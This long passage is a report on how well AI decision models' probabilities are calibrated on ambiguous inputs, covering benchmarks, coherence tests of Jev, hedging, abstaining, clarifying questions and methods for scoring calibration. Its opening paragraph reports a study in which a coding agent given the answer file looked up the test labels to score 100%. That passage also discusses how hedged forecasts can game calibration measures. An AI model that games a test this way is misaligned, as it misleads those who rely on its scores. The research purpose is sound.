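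Known probabilities can also expose implausibly high test scores. Dai and colleagues gave a coding agent the answers to a credit-risk test and asked it to write the most accurate program it could for those cases. In one trial, the program looked up the answers and matched 100% of the test labels. If the outcomes were drawn again from p*, the same predictions would be right 96.1% of the time, compared with 97.5% for the best possible predictor. Without the answer file, the program's accuracy fell to 83.8%.

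### What the simulated memos leave out

The memos come from templates with a fixed phrase for every fact, so Dai and colleagues can prove that the text contains all the facts that determine p* and no hint of what is hidden. A language model asked to write more natural memos might drop a fact or invent a revealing detail, and the calculated probability would then no longer apply.

But fixed phrases also remove the kind of ambiguity in the double-charge message, since a phrase such as "Access to refinancing is limited" has one plain meaning. *ProbabilityBench* tests outcomes that the input doesn't determine, not sentences with several readings or judgements on which competent people differ. A model that does well on it could still give a probability of 0.96 for a message that readers disagree about.

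The rules are also invented. For a theoretical paper, technical validity has a weight of 2.0 out of 10 and writing clarity has 1.1. A model that had learned how real conferences weigh these qualities might get a worse score for applying that knowledge. The test with no examples is the most vulnerable to this problem, because the model can rely only on its own knowledge.

### What decision models return, and what their makers claim

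TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* to Jev describes three types of question that the service answers. For a choice question, Jev returns the selected option, a probability for each option and a confidence value. For a score question, it returns a position on a rating scale, also with probabilities and a confidence value. For a yes-or-no question, which the company calls a "Noul" after the Bernoulli distribution, it returns only a number between 0 and 1.

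OpenAI's Decisions API and Google's Gemini Decision 1 offer the same three types. Owen (2026) explains in *What Gemini Decision 1 means for AI classification* that they differ mainly in the inputs they accept. Jev takes text and structured data, OpenAI's model also takes images, and Google's takes text, images, audio, video and PDFs. Decider also supports yes-or-no questions, and in Dai and colleagues' tests it returned the probability of a positive outcome directly.

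TypeSafe AI and Google both advertise their models as calibrated. Almeida writes that TypeSafe AI trained Jev to give "epistemically honest probabilities", using a method called Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. *Gemini Decisions API* (Choi and Yu, 2026) describes Google's model as providing "fast, calibrated multimodal decisions".

Almeida says "calibrated" means that higher confidence goes with higher accuracy. That is a much weaker property than calibration, because a model can have it even if all its probabilities are far too high. A company could use such a model to decide which messages to check first, but not to estimate how many refunds it would pay by mistake.

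### Do Jev and OpenAI return only 0 or 1?

Owen reports that Jev and OpenAI's model answer yes-or-no questions with 1.0 or 0.0, while Gemini gives graded values. He attributes this observation to the software developer Simon Willison, who asked Gemini four questions about a video of a stomping robot. Gemini gave about 0.92 for a robot, 0.05 for a dragon, 0.92 for the USA and 0.08 for France.

Neither of the first two models is limited to returning 0 or 1. If they were, they would be useless for estimating probabilities on ambiguous inputs. Their answer to the double-charge message, for example, would always be at least 40 percentage points from 0.6.

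The output formats leave little room for one possible explanation, that someone mistook a yes-or-no answer for its probability. TypeSafe AI lists no separate answer for this type of question, and *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (Willison, 2026) describes the result as a floating-point number between 0 and 1. The sample output in Willison's *Release* (2026) of a tool for OpenAI's service has a field called "probability" and no separate answer.

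Before calculating KL divergence, Dai and colleagues raised every probability below 0.001 to 0.001 and lowered every probability above 0.999 to 0.999. This would have changed every answer from a model that returned only 0 or 1. The table shows how many answers it changed for models including d1, a decision model from the company Liquid AI.

| Model | Yes-or-no answers | Below 0.001 or above 0.999 |
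|---|---|---|
| Jev | 18,000 | 0 |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 2,700 | 19 (0.7%) |
| Liquid d1 | 2,700 | 150 (5.6%) |
| Perplexity Decider | 2,700 | 230 (8.5%) |

Jev never returned 0 or 1 in this test, and OpenAI's model did so in fewer than 1% of its answers. Willison probably got 1.0 and 0.0 because he asked easy questions. In the sample output, for instance, OpenAI's model gives a probability of 0.0 that a photograph of two pelicans contains any mammals.

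In peer review, a paper with a serious validity flaw has no chance of acceptance, so 0 is the right probability for it. The table therefore doesn't show that Decider is overconfident.

Jev's choice questions behave differently from its yes-or-no questions. In Brom and Weigang's test, which used choice questions, Jev often gave one option a probability of exactly 1.00. This isn't necessarily a fault, because many of their requests were clear. But the range of values a user sees depends on the type of question as well as on the model.

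Owen's description of Jev and OpenAI is too broad, but he sensibly concludes from the robot video that developers should retest their thresholds when they change models. A program that acts on any probability above 0.95 would accept a 1.0 from one model and reject Gemini's 0.92 for the same obvious answer. Husain and Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, warn against using the default threshold of 0.5 without checking it on the task. Owen also points out that four questions about one video can't show whether Gemini's probabilities are calibrated.

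### Which tests isolate ambiguous inputs?

Tests on ordinary labelled data rarely separate ambiguity from error. Islam found that Jev's probabilities between 0.6 and 0.7 were too high on banking messages, but each message had only one label, so the test can't show whether those messages were ambiguous or were clear and Jev misclassified them.

Problems with calculable probabilities, such as Porcedda's, isolate uncertainty. Their text contains everything needed to find p*, so a wrong answer means the model failed to use that information. *ProbabilityBench* omits such figures, so the model has to estimate the probability from a description and past outcomes. This is closer to what a company asks of a decision model, since a customer's message doesn't include the probability that the customer wants a refund.

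Not every simulated benchmark has known probabilities. Dai and colleagues mention TypedBench, another recent benchmark for decision models, which also generates its cases artificially but labels them using explicit policy rules and provides no true probability for individual cases. It can test whether a model applies a rule, but it can't measure how far a model's probability is from p* on an ambiguous case.

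None of these tests includes texts on which readers disagree. ChaosNLI, which has 100 answers per item, can fill that gap. *Do a Typed-Decision Model's Probabilities Obey the Probability Axioms?* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tests Jev on ChaosNLI items, using a method that needs no labels.

### Do Jev's probabilities agree with each other?

Suppose a model gives 0.7 to "The customer wants a refund" and 0.6 to "The customer does not want a refund". Exactly one of the statements is true, so their probabilities must add up to 1. These add up to 1.3, so at least one is wrong, and the two errors total at least 0.3 whatever the right probability p* is.

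A program that acts on every probability above 0.5 would accept both statements. A gambler who treated the probabilities as fair prices and bought a ticket on each statement would pay 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3 and be certain to lose 0.3, because exactly one ticket would pay out 1. Probabilities that avoid such contradictions are called coherent.

Li, He and Li tested coherence on 160 texts, 100 from ChaosNLI and 60 from PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions. They withheld the researchers' conclusions from the PubMedQA texts. Each text has three possible labels, and the questions state that exactly one applies. For every label X, they asked Jev whether the label is X, whether it is not X, and whether it is one of the other two. They also asked Jev once per text to choose among the three labels.

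For comparison, Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, answered the same questions with its reasoning switched off. Its probabilities were taken both from the first token of its answer and from numbers it wrote. The table covers 480 pairs of "the label is X" and "the label is not X".

| Measure | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, written numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the sum from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
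| Pairs more than 0.1 from a sum of 1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| Pairs on the same side of 0.5 | 6.7% | 41.7% | 11.9% |
| Lowest possible average error per answer | 0.032 | 0.147 | 0.061 |

The last row is half of the first because the errors in a pair's two answers must add up to at least the gap between them. So Jev's probabilities on these texts are wrong by at least 3.2 percentage points on average, whichever labels are correct, and the real error could be much larger.

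Jev gives slightly different answers when someone repeats a request, but this variation would produce only about a fifth of its average gap. More confident models can also look more coherent, because two probabilities near 0 and 1 leave little room for a contradiction. Li, He and Li therefore compared Jev and Qwen's first-token probabilities on pairs where both gave similar values, and Jev was still more coherent.

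Jev was least consistent where its answers were uncertain. Its average gap was 0.080 on ChaosNLI, whose items have divided annotators, and 0.036 on PubMedQA. An earlier audit that Li, He and Li cite found a gap of only 0.016 on sorting texts by topic, a task with less room for disagreement. The datasets differ in other ways, but the pattern suggests that Jev contradicts itself more on the inputs where users most need a reliable intermediate probability.

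The test also shows a consistent bias. For any text, the true probabilities of the three labels sum to 1, so they average one third. Jev's yes-or-no probabilities for "the label is X" averaged 0.380, which is 4.7 points too high. Its probabilities for "the label is not X" averaged about 0.674, against a correct average of 0.667, so nearly all of the bias comes from the statements without "not". Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, and a developer who asks separately about each possible intent of a message could also get a total above 1.

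The probability also depends on the type of question. Jev's probability for a label differed by 0.09 on average between yes-or-no and choice questions. If one type gives 0.55 and the other 0.46, a threshold of 0.5 produces opposite decisions about the same text.

Jev can produce such conflicts because TypeSafe AI evaluates every question in isolation. According to Li, He and Li, the company says it doesn't guarantee that the answers will be consistent with one another. Yet its documentation advises developers to split a complex judgement into several simple questions and combine the answers in code. Combining them as probabilities is safe only if they are consistent.

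Jev's advantage over Qwen may not extend to other language models. Qwen's results varied greatly with the method used to get its probabilities, and when it wrote them as numbers, their sums were off by more than 0.1 less often than Jev's. In a study cited by Li, He and Li, GPT-5's probabilities for a statement and its opposite added up to almost exactly 1.

Developers can remove some of the inconsistency. When exactly one label applies, they can ask one multiple-choice question, whose probabilities already sum to 1. They can also divide separate yes-or-no probabilities by their total, which turns 0.57, 0.34 and 0.23 into about 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Either method makes the probabilities sum to 1, but they can still be wrong. For example, if a model gives the double-charge message 0.9 for "refund" and 0.1 for "no refund", the probabilities sum to 1 but are 30 points away from p*.

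## When is a cautious answer only hedging?

A probability of 0.6 is hedging only if the model's information supports a more extreme one. Suppose three models each give "refund" a probability of 0.6. The first is given the double-charge message, for which 0.6 matches p*. The second has never learned the word "reimburse" and gives 0.6 to every message containing it. 60% of those messages are refund requests, so 0.6 accurately reflects the model's limited information. The third is given messages like "I need a refund today". It picks the right answer for 98% of them but still gives "refund" only 0.6, which is hedging because its information supports a probability near 0.98.

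### Comparing clear and ambiguous versions

You can't tell from a single answer which of these models produced it, because they all give the same number and "refund" is a likely label in every case. A calibration test can't always reveal hedging either, because a model that always outputs the base rate is calibrated even if it could make more specific predictions.

It helps to give the model two versions of the same message, one clear and one ambiguous. "I was charged twice. What can you do about it?" could be paired with "I was charged twice. Please refund one of the payments." Over many such pairs, the three models would produce different results:

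| Reason for stating 0.6 | Stated on clear versions | Correct on clear versions | Stated on ambiguous versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| It matches p* | 0.98 | 98% | 0.60 |
| Ignorance | 0.60 | 60% | 0.60 |
| Hedging | 0.60 | 98% | 0.60 |

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to its answer to an ambiguous question. If the probability rises when the wording is made clear, the model was responding to the ambiguity. If it stays at 0.6, the model's accuracy on clearly worded versions of such questions shows whether it lacked the knowledge or was underconfident.

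### Calibration measures that reward hedging

A forecaster who hedges does better on some calibration measures than an honest one. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, show this for U-calibration error, a measure meant to protect people who act on forecasts. For each bounded proper scoring rule, it compares the forecaster's total penalty with the penalty for giving every event the same probability, using the best such probability in hindsight. The error is the largest amount by which the forecaster's penalty exceeds the other under any of these rules.

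In their example, a forecaster gives two events probabilities of 0 and 3/4. The first doesn't happen and the second does. A company that acts on any probability above 0.5 acts only on the second event, which is ideal. A company with a threshold of 0.9 acts on neither event and misses the second. A single probability for both events would not have helped that company, because to catch the second event it would have had to act on both, and it loses nine times as much from a wrong action as from a missed one. The U-calibration error is therefore zero, the same as for a forecaster who states 0 and 1, even though 3/4 is 25 points too low.

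Lowering the 1 to 3/4 carries no penalty here. Qiao and Zhao add that it can help, by diluting the noise in other forecasts of 3/4. This can happen with the expected calibration error (ECE), but not with U-calibration itself, because no proper rule penalises 3/4 less than 1 when the event happens. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives four events a probability of 3/4, and only two of them happen. The forecaster then faces four more events and knows that all of them will happen.

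| Forecast for the four certain events | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest) | 0.125 | 0.156 |
| 3/4 (hedged) | 0 | 0.188 |

With the hedge, all eight forecasts are 3/4 and six of the eight events happen, so the ECE is zero. The Brier score, which is proper, gets worse because each hedge adds (1/4)² = 0.0625 to the penalty for that event.

This trick requires the forecaster to see earlier outcomes, and a model answering a fixed set of test questions can't see them. Another of Qiao and Zhao's examples works without that information. Half of the events have a probability of 1/5 and half have 4/5, but the forecaster states 2/5 for the first half and 3/5 for the second. These hedged forecasts almost always have a U-calibration error of exactly zero, while the expected error of forecasts that state the true probabilities grows with the square root of the number of events.

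The honest forecaster's error comes from chance. If 23 of 100 events with a probability of 1/5 happen, a company with a threshold of 0.21 for acting would have done better to act on all of them, so the measure counts the honest forecast as a mistake. Forecasts of 2/5 and 3/5 are far enough from the observed frequencies to avoid this error. But they raise the expected Brier score from 0.16 to 0.20, and their ECE would also be high because each is off by 20 percentage points.

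Qiao and Zhao propose a replacement called step calibration error. For each threshold, it adds up outcome minus forecast over all forecasts at or below that threshold, then takes the total that is largest in size, whether positive or negative. For the forecasts of 0 and 3/4, this gives 1/4 instead of zero.

### Do models hedge too much or too little in words?

Most users see a model's words instead of its probabilities, and those words usually contain too little hedging. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Wrong with Confidence* by asking five open-weight models 142 factual questions, once in full and once without the detail that identifies the subject. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

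When the detail was missing, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. When they did answer, 52.0% of their answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions. Yet the wrong answers contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might" about as often for incomplete questions (27.3%) as for complete ones (22.3%). Among all answers, right and wrong, the share with a hedge rose only from about 14% for complete questions to 22% for incomplete ones.

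These figures may overstate the problem, because the raters didn't count "likely" as a hedge and the prompt asked for concise answers. But when a question could be about more than one chief, an answer that names a tribe is a guess, and most of the answers didn't indicate that.

Models can have information about their uncertainty without expressing it. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and a model must find it among 24. When asked separately for a probability for each piece, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 gave more spread-out probabilities for vaguer instructions. In the task itself, the models asked for clarification on only 3.5% to 16.7% of turns.

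Some evidence also suggests that models can be too cautious. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models 100 simulated estimates of an event's probability. The models chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, and one of seven for how uncertain the estimates were. GPT-5.4's likelihood phrases were within 0.08 of expert values on average. For uncertainty, every model kept to moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain", however much the estimates varied.

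Cerda-Mardini and colleagues see this as a tendency towards noncommittal language, though they acknowledge that some of it may be appropriate restraint. Their test can't distinguish between the two because it included no case where a phrase such as "completely uncertain" would have been right. The standard deviation of the simulated estimates never exceeded about 7 percentage points.

### Do the phrases match the model's probabilities?

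Readers can tell little about a model's confidence from the hedging phrase it chooses. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 datasets. They measured a model's confidence in a sentence as the share of its other replies to the same question that didn't contradict that sentence, then averaged these scores for each hedging phrase.

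A model's average confidence was similar across different phrases, and these averages changed from task to task. For Llama-3.1-8B, a phrase's average differed from the model's confidence in new sentences containing that phrase by 0.16 within the same dataset and 0.29 in other datasets.

In Liu and Cohan's results, a model's tendency to hedge at all was mainly what carried over between tasks. Qwen3-32B's rankings of its phrases had a correlation of 0.88 across datasets when they counted the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases, but only 0.27 when it was excluded. The correlation also fell for most of the other models they report.

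Studies differ on whether hedges are better calibrated than token probabilities. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by repeated sampling, hedges and written numbers. Tao and colleagues had found that hedges were better calibrated than token probabilities. The results may differ because Tao and colleagues averaged token probabilities over the whole reply, including its short reasoning, while Terranova and colleagues used only the probabilities of the four answer letters.

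### How do readers understand a hedge?

A hedge gives readers only a rough idea of the probability. Terranova and colleagues asked between seven and ten native speakers of each language for the lowest and highest confidence that a phrase suggested. The average range in English was 0.39 to 0.61, and average widths across languages were between 0.22 and 0.29. Speakers of different languages also interpreted the same level of certainty differently. Japanese speakers, for instance, gave lower values to confident phrases than speakers of most other languages did.

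"Possible" is an especially poor choice. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use and understand it to mean anything from 17% to 89%. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put numbers on 11 words that express uncertainty. The models mostly came close to the averages from human studies, but they put "possible" at about 51%, compared with 37% for people. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, also found that models often attach much less uncertainty to the word than people do. If a model estimates a 50% chance that a customer wants a refund and writes that it's "possible", an average reader will understand something closer to 37%.

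One remedy is to rewrite the answer so that its wording conveys how likely it is to be correct. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimate that probability, look up phrases that convey it, and then have a language model work them into the text. This improved calibration by up to 58%. But language models rather than people judged what each phrase conveys, so the method could inherit differences like the one over "possible".

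### What a correct 0.6 is worth

Suppose a rightful refund gains the company 1, a wrongful one costs it 4, and not paying is worth 0. If the refund is rightful with probability p, paying is worth

p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4

on average, which is positive only when p is above 0.8. At p* = 0.6, paying loses 1.0. If the model says 0.96, the company's software expects to gain 0.8, pays the refund, and loses 1.0 on average.

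The table applies this to the earlier set of 1,000 messages, 900 of them clear (p* = 1) and 100 ambiguous (p* = 0.6).

| Stated on clear messages | Stated on ambiguous messages | Refunds paid | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 900 | 900 |
| 0.96 | 0.96 | 1,000 | 800 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

The model that always outputs 0.96 is calibrated, so the total forecast from its probability is correct (1,000 × 0.8 = 800). Because the company's accounts would match that forecast, they wouldn't show that it could have earned another 100 by holding back the ambiguous refunds. The model that always outputs 0.6 does far worse. That probability is right for the ambiguous messages, but hedging on the clear ones costs the company 900.

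With these costs, a model that assigned 0.3 to the ambiguous messages would lead to the same decisions as one that assigned 0.6. The exact value matters when the costs change. If a wrongful refund costs only 1, the threshold falls to 0.5, and paying the refund when p* = 0.6 earns 0.2 on average. Hedging the probability down to 0.45 would lose that gain.

### Abstaining

Instead of giving a number, a model can decline to answer. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use a rule that pays 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for "IDK" ("I don't know"). An answer that is correct with probability p earns

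p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t

on average, so answering is worthwhile only when p is above t. With t = 0.8, the rewards are 0.2, −0.8 and 0, which are the refund values divided by five. Without a penalty for mistakes, even an answer with a 1% chance of being right would be worth giving.

Telling a model the rule doesn't guarantee that it will abstain at the right times. Terven and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B with t set to 0.65 and 0.85, and these are averages over the two:

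| Method | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: reward | NQ-Open: answered | NQ-Open: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule stated in the prompt | 79.4% | −0.141 | 57.1% | −0.279 |
| Model's own confidence, recalibrated | 20.2% | 0.024 | 10.7% | −0.031 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 0.042 | 9.5% | −0.012 |
| Always "IDK" | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The selector is a separately trained copy of the model that estimates whether an answer is correct and releases it only if the estimate is above a threshold t. It worked on TriviaQA, where Terven and colleagues had trained and calibrated it. On NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, it did worse than never answering, partly because the automatic grader rejected some valid answers. After a partial review by hand, the selector's average reward was −0.004, which is indistinguishable from zero.

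Abstaining makes sense when a mistake would be serious and someone else, such as a clerk who checks the account, can take the case. But it also discards information. From "IDK", the clerk learns only that p is below the threshold and can't distinguish a message at 0.75 from one at 0.1. The company also can't apply a different threshold later. Reporting the probability is better when several people who weigh mistakes differently will use the same output.

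### Listing the readings

A model can also answer every plausible reading of a question. For the earlier question about the snake in The Jungle Book, it could name the voice actor in each of the two films. Each name alone might have a probability near one half of being the one the user wanted, but the full reply almost certainly contains it, and the user doesn't have to write again.

Giving an answer for each reading works when there are only a few readings and the user can recognise the right one. It doesn't work for "Of which tribe was this chief?" because the list of chiefs would be very long. It also doesn't help software that must decide whether to pay a refund. Models rarely do anything like this unprompted. In Sadi and colleagues' test, only 5.7% of the answers to incomplete questions stated which subject the model had assumed or mentioned that context was missing.

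### Asking a clarifying question

The value of a clarifying question depends on how likely the reply is to change the decision. Suppose the customer's reply always settles whether the refund is rightful. The company then pays only the rightful refunds and earns p on average, minus the cost of asking. Without asking, it earns 5p − 4 if p is above 0.8 and nothing otherwise. The question is therefore worth p below the threshold and 4(1 − p) above it:

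| Probability that the refund is rightful | Best result without asking | Most that asking is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

If asking a question carries a penalty of 0.2 for staff time and annoyance, the company should ask at a probability of 0.6 but not at 0.96. A model that assigns 0.96 to the double-charge message therefore leads the company to skip a question it should ask and to pay by mistake.

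Asking a clarifying question is the best response when the user knows the missing fact and can supply it quickly, but it achieves nothing when no reply could settle the matter. For example, a customer can say whether they want a refund today but may not know whether they will cancel next month. Similarly, the author of a comment can't settle whether other people find it hateful.

### The case against hedging

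Many users need an answer more than a description of the uncertainty. A clerk sorting a hundred messages has to put each one somewhere, and "it could be a refund request" doesn't help with that. If the two possible mistakes are equally bad, the clerk should act on the more likely answer even if its probability is only 0.51. Caution can also leave users without the answers they need, and accuracy figures don't show this because a model that declines every question never makes a mistake.

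Poorly placed hedges can also lead users to reject good answers. Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people recorded moves from the puzzle and asked whether the model had picked the right piece. People accepted 78% of the wrong moves when they saw the model's original messages. When the messages described the piece precisely and added a hedge to the wrong moves, people accepted 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the right ones.

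But the researchers had placed those hedges knowing which moves were wrong. When they instead placed hedges using the model's own uncertainty, which identified wrong moves only slightly better than chance, people became more cautious without judging any better.

These objections apply to vague or badly placed hedges, and to withholding an answer. A model can give both its best answer and an accurate probability. For the double-charge message, it could write "Probably a refund request; about 60% of readers would say so." The clerk can then file the message under refunds, and the refund software can still withhold payment.

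## How should calibration be tested on ambiguous inputs?

Testing calibration on ambiguous inputs requires several independent labels per input, some to find the ambiguous inputs and others to score the model. With one label per input, a tester can check whether the model is calibrated on average but can't measure how far its probabilities are from p*.

### Before scoring

The tester first has to say what the probability refers to. "The message asks for a refund" is too vague. "A randomly chosen member of the billing staff, shown only the message, says that it asks for a refund" specifies the event, the population and the available information. From this, the tester also knows how to collect labels.

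The labels should be random draws from that population, because majority labels reward a model for extreme probabilities on messages that divide readers. If a dataset stores only the share of annotators who chose each answer, the tester can draw labels from those shares. Tao and colleagues draw one label per input, compute the expected calibration error (ECE), and average the result over 100 repetitions.

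*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) instead treats each label as an unreliable copy of one true answer. If annotators get a fact wrong 10% of the time, a model that correctly gives the true answer a probability of 1 has a measured ECE of 0.10 instead of 0. This is a problem only if the model's probabilities are meant to predict the fact rather than the annotator's answer.

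Some models give different probabilities when someone repeats a request. Porcedda therefore ran each problem ten times and averaged the answers, but an average can look better than any of the answers in it. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) examines forecasts of whether cancer trials would be completed. Over six runs, DeepSeek's forecasts jumped between 0% and 100% for 21% of the trials in one subset. Their average might be close to p*, but a user who asks once gets 0% or 100%. If users will ask only once, the tester should score single answers.

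ECE should also be paired with a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, because a model that gives every message the base rate has an ECE of zero. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares Brier scores on 3,000 resolved prediction-market questions, using the base rate as a reference. It also gives an interval for the difference between two models' scores on the questions both answered.

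### Sorting inputs by ambiguity

The tester should report calibration separately for clear and ambiguous inputs, and can sort the inputs by how often annotators agree. But the tester must not use the same labels to sort the inputs and to score the model.

Suppose p* is 0.8 for every message, and the model states 0.8 each time. Five readers label each message, and the tester calls a message clear if all five agree.

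| Group | Share of messages | "Refund" among the same five labels | "Refund" among new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 33% | 99.9% | 80% |
| At least one disagrees | 67% | 70.3% | 80% |

All the messages are equally ambiguous and every probability is right. But when the model is scored against the same five labels used to sort the messages, it looks 20 points underconfident on the "clear" ones and 10 points overconfident on the "ambiguous" ones. These errors come from the sorting, because a message counts as "clear" when its labels happen to agree. Scoring the model against labels from new readers removes both errors.

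*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes the same problem in forecasts of extreme events. In its simulation, the best possible forecaster had an average error of 0.64, and one who added 2.5 to every forecast had an average error of 2.51. On the largest 5% of outcomes, however, the biased forecaster had the lower average error, 1.16 against 1.35. Statisticians call this kind of reuse circular analysis or "double dipping", and *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* includes it.

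Sorting messages by the model's own probabilities avoids this bias, as Lerch and colleagues explain, but it misses ambiguous messages that the model treats as clear. If testers write matched clear and ambiguous versions of each message, they already know which ones are ambiguous and don't need labels to sort them.

Sorting messages with only a few labels will put some in the wrong group. This makes the groups less distinct, but a model that outputs p* still passes the calibration test in both.

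*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) shows why it can help to report results separately by level of annotator agreement. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far four models' probabilities are from the shares of annotators who chose each label. Where annotators fully agreed, Qwen3-8B had a much lower divergence than the other models (0.314 against 0.448 to 0.561). Where they fully disagreed, its lead was much smaller (0.567 against 0.630 to 0.654). Sorting inputs by agreement can account for part of such a change if the same labels are used to form the groups and calculate the shares.

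### Measuring the distance from p* with two labels

Let Y1 and Y2 be two readers' labels for one message, with 1 for "refund" and 0 for "no refund". If the labels are independent given the message, the expected product equals the product of the expected values:

E[(q − Y1)(q − Y2)] = (q − p*)(q − p*) = (q − p*)²

Averaging (q − Y1)(q − Y2) over many messages therefore estimates the model's mean squared distance from p*, even though nobody knows p* for any single message. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (Mimori, Sasada and colleagues, 2020) gives a general formula for two or more labels per input, which reduces to this product when there are two.

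Here are 25 messages with p* = 0.6, with each pair of labels appearing exactly as often as expected:

| Two readers' labels | Messages | Product if q = 0.6 | Product if q = 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "refund" | 9 | 0.16 | 0.0016 |
| One of each | 12 | −0.24 | −0.0384 |
| Both "no refund" | 4 | 0.36 | 0.9216 |
| Average over the 25 | | 0 | 0.1296 |

The square root of 0.1296 is 0.36, the distance between 0.96 and 0.6. The tester must keep the negative products, because replacing them with zero would make every model look worse.

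Comparing q with the share of the two readers who said "refund" would overstate the model's error. That share can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so a model that correctly states 0.6 would get a mean squared distance of 0.12 instead of 0. Mimori and colleagues simulated a perfect predictor and found that their formula largely removed this bias, even with two labels per input.

The same pairs also give an estimate of the lowest achievable Brier score, which is the average of p*(1 − p*). Two readers disagree with probability 2p*(1 − p*), so half the share of split pairs estimates this average. In the table, 12 of 25 pairs are split, so the estimate is 0.24.

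Johnson and colleagues prove that paired yes-or-no labels also allow informative confidence intervals for p*, even if the model is miscalibrated.

The derivation assumes that the two labels are independent given the message. If they are correlated, their covariance is added to the estimate. For example, if p* = 0.6 and the second reader copies the first one's answer 10% of the time, this adds 0.1 × 0.24 = 0.024, so a perfect model looks about 15 points off. Using the same two readers for every message can also bias the estimate. If both say "refund" 70% of the time when the population says it 60% of the time, a perfect model looks 10 points off, however many messages they label.

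Each message should therefore get its own random pair of readers. If some readers label many messages, the analysis has to account for each reader's labelling habits. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) finds that ignoring annotators' behaviour across items makes p-values much too small, so chance differences between models can look real.

For one message, the variance of the product is

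v² + 2v(q − p*)², where v = p*(1 − p*)

At p* = 0.6, the per-message standard deviation is 0.24 for a model that states 0.6 and 0.35 for one that states 0.96. With 25 messages, the second model's estimated squared distance of 0.13 would have a standard error of 0.07. Small errors are much harder to detect. If a model is 10 points off on every message, the squared distance is only 0.01, and about 2,500 messages are needed for that to be two standard errors above zero.

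### Calibration within groups

Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated within every group on a chosen list. The groups can overlap, so one message can count as ambiguous, short and Portuguese. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) uses topics as an example of groups. If medicine is on the list, the model's probabilities have to be right on average for medical questions. Multicalibration doesn't guarantee this for groups left off the list, so a model can be multicalibrated across languages and still be far too confident on ambiguous messages.

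The model that gives 0.96 to all 1,000 messages has an overall calibration error of zero. Testing clear and ambiguous messages separately shows that its probability is 4 points too low on the 900 clear messages and 36 points too high on the 100 ambiguous ones.

Dai and colleagues multiply each group's gap by the group's share of all inputs and report the largest result. Here the ambiguous group gets 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036 and the clear group gets 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036, so the results are equal even though the ambiguous group's gap is nine times as large. A test concerned with ambiguity should also report the unweighted gap of 0.36.

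Dai and colleagues also prove that none of their weighted gaps can exceed √(KL/2), where KL is the model's KL divergence from p*. A KL divergence of 0.02, for example, limits every weighted gap to 0.1, whereas a low ECE does not guarantee that every gap is small.

The way answers are grouped can substantially change the measured calibration error. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.028 for Jev's choice probabilities over all answers, but three large datasets supplied 63% of those answers. When ECE was calculated separately for each of the 22 datasets, the average was 0.061, and Jev was overconfident on 20 of them.

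### What would a perfect forecaster score?

Even a perfect forecaster gets a positive ECE on a finite test set. ECE adds up the sizes of the gaps, so chance differences above and below the diagonal can't cancel between bins. The table gives a perfect forecaster's expected ECE on 100 messages with one label each, divided into equally large bins.

| Number of bins | All p* close to 0.6 | All p* close to 0.99 |
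|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Labels vary more when p* is near one half, so the bias in ECE is several times as large on ambiguous messages as on clear ones. A tester who compares raw ECEs could wrongly conclude that a perfect forecaster does badly on ambiguous messages.

In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) ran a million simulations of a perfectly calibrated model, each with 200 forecasts and 15 equally wide bins, and found that the expected calibration error (ECE) was consistently well above zero. This bias can lead developers to choose the wrong recalibration method. When Roelofs and colleagues used the standard ECE to choose a method for each of ten image classifiers, they got the best one for three. When they used a version that adjusts the number of bins to the data, they got the best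 one for seven.

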